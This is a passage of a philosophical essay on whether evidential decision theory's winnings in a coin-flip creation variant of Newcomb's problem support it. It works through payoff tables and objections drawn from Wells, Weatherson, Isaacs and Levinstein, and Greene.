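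A defender of EDT might object that the third row shouldn't count, because the rich agents in it disobey their own theory. We could restrict the comparison to agents who act as their theory recommends. Among them, every EDT follower takes one box and has the million, and every CDT follower takes both and has $1,000. But this again compares agents by act. It shows that one-boxing goes with wealth, which nobody disputes, and it excludes the EDT followers who tried to one-box and couldn't.

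The last row is the most favourable for EDT, because the theory's advice does determine who gets created after heads. But it doesn't favour EDT over other reasons for one-boxing, because an agent who one-boxes out of superstition also exists only after heads and is just as rich.

### The three teachers

The commenter who invented the three gurus wanted to test theories by teaching them. Each guru has one heads pupil and one tails pupil, and one child in every pair ends up doing the opposite of what she was taught. For example, the EDT guru's tails pupil tries to take only the opaque box but takes both and gets $1,000. Since every pair earns the same $1,001,000, the commenter concludes that we can't credit EDT with the heads pupil's million while ignoring the tails pupil who learned the same theory.

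In the comments on *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Treutlein replies that if the teachers change how the children decide, the correlation between the coin and the act disappears, and the children no longer face the original problem. If the correlation survives, he says, Omega must have allowed for the lessons. It could have made the tails children unable to find EDT convincing, so that they two-box willingly, without their hands disobeying them. He compares this to a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor made its forecast ten years ago, taking into account that the agent would later study with one of the teachers. The agent still feels free to choose.

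The commenter answered that this depends on what the predictor worked out ten years ago. If it foresaw the lessons and their effect, the agent should one-box. If it worked out only what her younger self would have done if offered the boxes then, the forecast no longer depends on how she decides now, so she should two-box.

Treutlein is right that the story as told describes an override. Under selection by choice, a tails child would end her lessons persuaded that she should take both boxes, even if she had studied with the EDT teacher. But if we work out what each pair earns under each of his two replies, the EDT teacher's pupils are no richer under either.

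| What the lessons do | EDT teacher's pair | CDT teacher's pair |
|---|---|---|
| An override defeats them (the original story) | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| They determine the act, so the correlation disappears | $1,000,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Omega allowed for them when it created the children | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, with a perfect forecast after the lessons | $2,000,000 | $2,000 |

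In the second row, the EDT teacher's tails child takes only an empty box and gets nothing, while the CDT teacher's heads child takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. So if teaching breaks the correlation, the CDT teacher's pupils do better. In the third row, the EDT teacher persuades only the heads child, and the CDT teacher persuades only the tails child. The children who end up believing in EDT are all rich, but being sent to the EDT teacher did not make them rich. In Newcomb's problem, being sent to the EDT teacher does make a child rich, provided the predictor forecasts after the lessons.

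Treutlein could fairly say that a created agent wants to know which act to perform, not which teacher to visit, and that she can't learn this from the equal totals. But the equal totals do undermine the inference that EDT gives good advice from the fact that one-boxers are richer, because they mean that EDT has no effect on anyone's wealth that could explain the difference.

### Opportunities and decisions

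Wells explains the gap by distinguishing agents who do well because of their decisions from agents who do well because of their opportunities. In his example, Bluecomb, the boxes are those of Newcomb's problem, but yesterday an observer put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent's eyes seemed to be blue. Blue and Green each face this problem every month. Blue has blue eyes and always one-boxes, while Green has green eyes and always two-boxes. Blue is soon far richer, although she leaves $1,000 behind every month and Green takes everything she can.

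Nobody would infer that Blue chooses well, but Wells argues that people make the same mistake about one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans each person's brain for some property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then rich because people with that property get the chance to win a million.

This supports the critics in the coin flip case. Before the agent exists, the coin determines both what is in the box and whether Omega will create a one-boxer or a two-boxer. Every one-boxer therefore gets a full box and every two-boxer an empty one, even though the coin is fair. Wells uses a fair coin to guarantee equal opportunity in another example, but there the coin determines only what is in the box. Agents with different habits face that box repeatedly, so each finds the better contents half the time.

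The analogy with Bluecomb isn't perfect. As Wells notes, EDT recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb to anyone who knows the colour of her own eyes, since her act then gives her no new information. Wells invented the theory that recommends one-boxing there, and he calls it the insane theory. The created agent can't check how the coin fell, so her act gives her evidence about it. A defender of EDT can therefore say that Blue ignores what she knows, while the created agent uses all of it.

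*Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, states in general terms the requirement behind Wells's argument, that a difference in success matters only if the agents all face the same choice. Its example is a dinner at which the host offers supporters of CDT a five-star menu and supporters of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The supporters of CDT eat better, but this doesn't show that CDT is true, because the two groups were given different options.

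Heads agents and tails agents start with the same information, the same desires and the same ½ probability of heads. If that is enough for them to face the same choice, the comparison is fair, and the agents who reason to one-boxing always do better than those who reason to two-boxing from the same starting point. This is the best argument for counting the winnings in evidential decision theory's favour. For Wells, though, the circumstances also include every fact outside the agent's control that determines what her acts would bring about, so an agent with a full box and an agent with an empty one face different circumstances. An evidentialist will ask why a difference that neither agent can detect should make the comparison unfair, and a causal theorist will answer that this difference accounts for nearly all the money.

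### A fair coin that costs EDT money

Wells then constructs the case Lewis thought impossible, or at least a similar one. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying gives her nothing extra, so it seems she should take it for free.

After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box, and then sets a light.

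| Box contains | Forecast | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | She takes it for free | On |
| Cheque | She buys it | On or off, by a second coin toss |
| Invoice | She takes it for free | On or off, by a second coin toss |
| Invoice | She buys it | Off |

Before deciding about the box, she may look at the light at no cost or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Suppose the predictor never errs. If she sees that the light is on, buying is certain evidence of the cheque, because the light would be off if she were going to buy a box with an invoice in it. Buying is worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the invoice, so its value is

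⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000 ≈ $2,667.

EDT recommends buying. If the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while buying leaves a one-third chance of the cheque and is worth

⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667.

EDT again recommends buying. But before she looks, neither act is evidence about the box, so taking it for free is worth $1,000 and buying it is worth −$2,000. An evidential decision theorist who foresees this expects to waste $3,000 if she looks. Instead of looking, she pays the $2,000 and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

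In Newcomb Coin Toss, both agents find the cheque half the time, so unequal opportunities can't explain why one of them grows poor. The coin flip creation problem lacks this equality of opportunity. Wells concludes that the agents' winnings count against EDT in Newcomb Coin Toss, even though they didn't count in its favour in Newcomb's problem.

Evidentialists can reply that EDT agents do worse because they can't commit themselves in advance. An EDT agent who could bind herself at the start to look and then take the box for free would do so, and would earn as much as the causal theorist. Wells answers that causal theorists in this problem can't bind themselves either and still make money, so the inability to commit doesn't explain the difference.

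Ahmed gave a stronger reply in 2020, which Weatherson reports. At the first stage, the EDT agent expects to use EDT later, and the CDT agent expects to use CDT. They therefore have different evidence about something that matters to their choice, which makes the comparison unfair. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, and say that the two agents face different decision problems. Weatherson objects that the reply would also undermine the original argument. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows she follows EDT expects a full box, and an agent who knows she follows CDT expects an empty one. If a difference in such beliefs makes a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't use their wealth as an argument there.

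Weatherson seems right about agents who know their own theory. The coin flip case is slightly better for the evidentialist, because under selection by choice an agent need not know how she will reason, and heads and tails agents can begin with identical beliefs. Their beliefs diverge once they near a decision, but this would happen with any agents deliberating about an informative act.

### A signalling game

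Weatherson's own case avoids Ahmed's objection. Only the agent, called Chooser, sees how a fair coin lands, and she then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon has already predicted, with near-perfect accuracy, what she would announce after each result, and it now tries to guess how the coin landed. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows:

| Coin | Chooser says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
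|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up, since the worst outcome from Up is better than the best from Down. The theories differ after tails. If the demon has predicted that Chooser says Up after both results, it learns nothing from hearing Up and guesses at random. Up is then worth 34, the average of 40 and 28. Down would surprise the demon and also leave it guessing, and is worth 22. If the demon has predicted Down after tails, it takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails. Up is then worth 40 and Down 44.

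EDT assumes that the prediction matches the act, so it compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and recommends Down. Its followers get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Weatherson compares them with followers of a causal theory that Dmitri Gallow has defended. In this problem, it recommends the act with the larger total across the two possible predictions, which is Up (34 + 40 = 74, against 22 + 44 = 66). Since these agents always say Up, the demon always guesses at random, and they average

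(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

EDT loses because its policy after tails lets the demon infer from "Up" that the coin landed heads, so an EDT agent never collects the 400. After tails, the two kinds of agent have the same beliefs about what they would have done after heads. Weatherson therefore argues that their different choices don't come from the kind of difference in evidence that Ahmed complained about.

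The evidentialist's best answer is that the case doesn't support CDT as a whole. Weatherson lists several causal theories that disagree about the tails choice, and some of them, including one by Frank Arntzenius, give the same advice as EDT and would also average 42. Weatherson accepts this. His target is the argument from success, not EDT. If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, neither theory changes its advice, but EDT's average of 42 is now higher. The payoff after heads determines which theory's followers are richer, but it doesn't affect what anyone should do after tails, which is the only point where the theories disagree.

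Weatherson concludes that success arguments show which theory an agent would have done best to adopt at the outset. This question is an awkward fit for EDT and CDT, which evaluate acts by what follows or is likely given the agent's present situation. It better suits theories such as FDT that judge procedures or policies, though Weatherson leaves open whether their defenders may use such arguments. The question is even more awkward in the coin flip case, since no created agent had a starting point at which to adopt a theory.

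### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein want a case in which EDT's advice is plainly foolish, without unusual predictors or plans that change midway. In their example, kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will release John if it landed heads or torture him if it landed tails. He sits through two rounds in a cell. In the first, a light flashes green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it is certain to flash red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will make the same choice each time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

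If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this might be the second round, and the device might be showing red only because he rigged it earlier, so the red light is weaker evidence of tails. In a version that removes a technical complication, Isaacs and Levinstein put the chance of torture at about 87% given that he pays. John cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the money, because nothing he does affects the coin.

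Counting red lights over many kidnappings shows where the improvement comes from. Johns who don't pay see an average of 1 red light each, and 0.9 of these (90%) precede torture. Johns who pay see an average of 1.09, of which 0.945 (about 87%) precede torture. The kidnappers torture half of each group. Those who pay spend an average of $1.09 per kidnapping and get only extra red lights, which make each light weaker evidence of torture.

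EDT's followers could cite a million dollars in its favour in the coin flip case, but in this case the argument from success counts against EDT. Payers are tortured as often as non-payers and have less money, and anyone can see this in advance. Isaacs and Levinstein restate Ahmed and Price's argument with paying in place of two-boxing, which leads to the conclusion that EDT recommends the foreseeably worse option.

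Evidentialists have two replies that would change the recommendation. First, they could require that an option still look best to an agent who is certain she will choose it. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this would probably stop John from paying, but note that such requirements sometimes forbid every available act. Second, evidentialists could adopt the view that John should learn from the light only that he sees red at least once. The chance of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays, so EDT recommends not paying. Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject this view. They also avoid it by making one round's light bright and the other's dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. Their figure of 87% comes from that version.

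A more general reply covers John, the signalling game and Newcomb Coin Toss. In each, an EDT agent who could settle her whole policy before receiving any evidence would choose the more successful one. She would never pay in John, always say Up in the signalling game, and look at the light but take the box for free in Newcomb Coin Toss. Updateless EDT therefore avoids all three losses. But in the coin flip case, a policy of one-boxing fills no extra boxes, so a defender who adopts this earlier standpoint to answer the three counterexamples can no longer treat the created agents' winnings as money that their policy produced.

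### Success as the standard

Greene thinks success is the right standard for decision theories, provided we test for it properly. He models decision theory on medical research, where a researcher varies one thing, such as a drug, holds other causes fixed, and observes the effect. In decision theory, the experiments are imaginary and their results follow from the description of the problem, but we still have to decide what to vary.

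If we vary the act in Newcomb's problem and hold the forecast fixed, two-boxing earns an extra $1,000. If we instead vary the agent's decision theory before the predictor examines her, one-boxing theories earn about $1,000,000 and two-boxing theories about $1,000. Greene believes people who favour one-boxing are often responding to the second comparison. He requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, and that the rewards not depend on which theory someone holds as such. If a demon killed everyone who accepts CDT, that wouldn't show that CDT is a bad theory, just as a flu treatment wouldn't be bad because somebody poisoned the patients who took it.

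This last condition bears on two rows of the earlier comparison. If Omega installs EDT after heads just because it is EDT, or puts CDT there and overrides it, the resulting lead reflects Omega's preferences. Selection by choice meets the condition, since Omega cares only about the act. But it conflicts with another of Greene's restrictions, which concerns problems where the prediction occurs before the agent is born, so that her decision theory can't causally influence the reward. Greene says that in such a case we might be studying how well an "agent generator" works rather than how rationally the resulting agents decide.

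Omega and its coin are an agent generator in this sense. To test a theory by Greene's method, we would have to install it in an agent after her creation, as in the experiment with randomly assigned decision rules, and CDT would then earn $1,000 more than EDT. Greene reaches a similar verdict on the smoking lesion, where he says abstaining prevents only the pleasure of smoking.

Greene doesn't think EDT's record in Newcomb's problem vindicates it either, because its success doesn't extend to similar cases. Schwarz describes a version in which both boxes are transparent. Almost everyone who takes just the box on the right gets a million dollars, but Schwarz considers two-boxing rational, since the agent can see what she is giving up. EDT also recommends two-boxing, so its followers usually leave with $1,000.

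The coin flip case has a transparent version too. Suppose Omega uses selection by choice with two designs and builds the wrong one once in a hundred creations. One design follows EDT, and the other one-boxes stubbornly whatever it sees. An EDT agent who can see the contents takes both boxes, so Omega usually builds her after tails. She averages

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000,

while the stubborn one-boxer averages $990,000. By the standard that Treutlein's argument uses, EDT is now the losing theory. An evidentialist can explain that the stubborn agents were lucky in how the coin fell and foolish to leave a visible $1,000 behind. A causal decision theorist says the same about the one-boxers in the original case.

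In the original case the contents are hidden, so the evidentialist can resist that comparison by insisting that agents should choose on the evidence they have. Greene allows for an experiment suited to this view, which holds fixed only what is evidentially independent of the act. The coin isn't independent in this way, so we let it vary, record what happens to agents who perform each act, and find that one-boxers do far better. This experiment measures a correlation rather than an effect, which Greene expects evidentialists to accept. But anyone who doubts that rational choice should follow such correlations will also doubt that this is the right experiment, so its result gives them no independent reason to adopt EDT.
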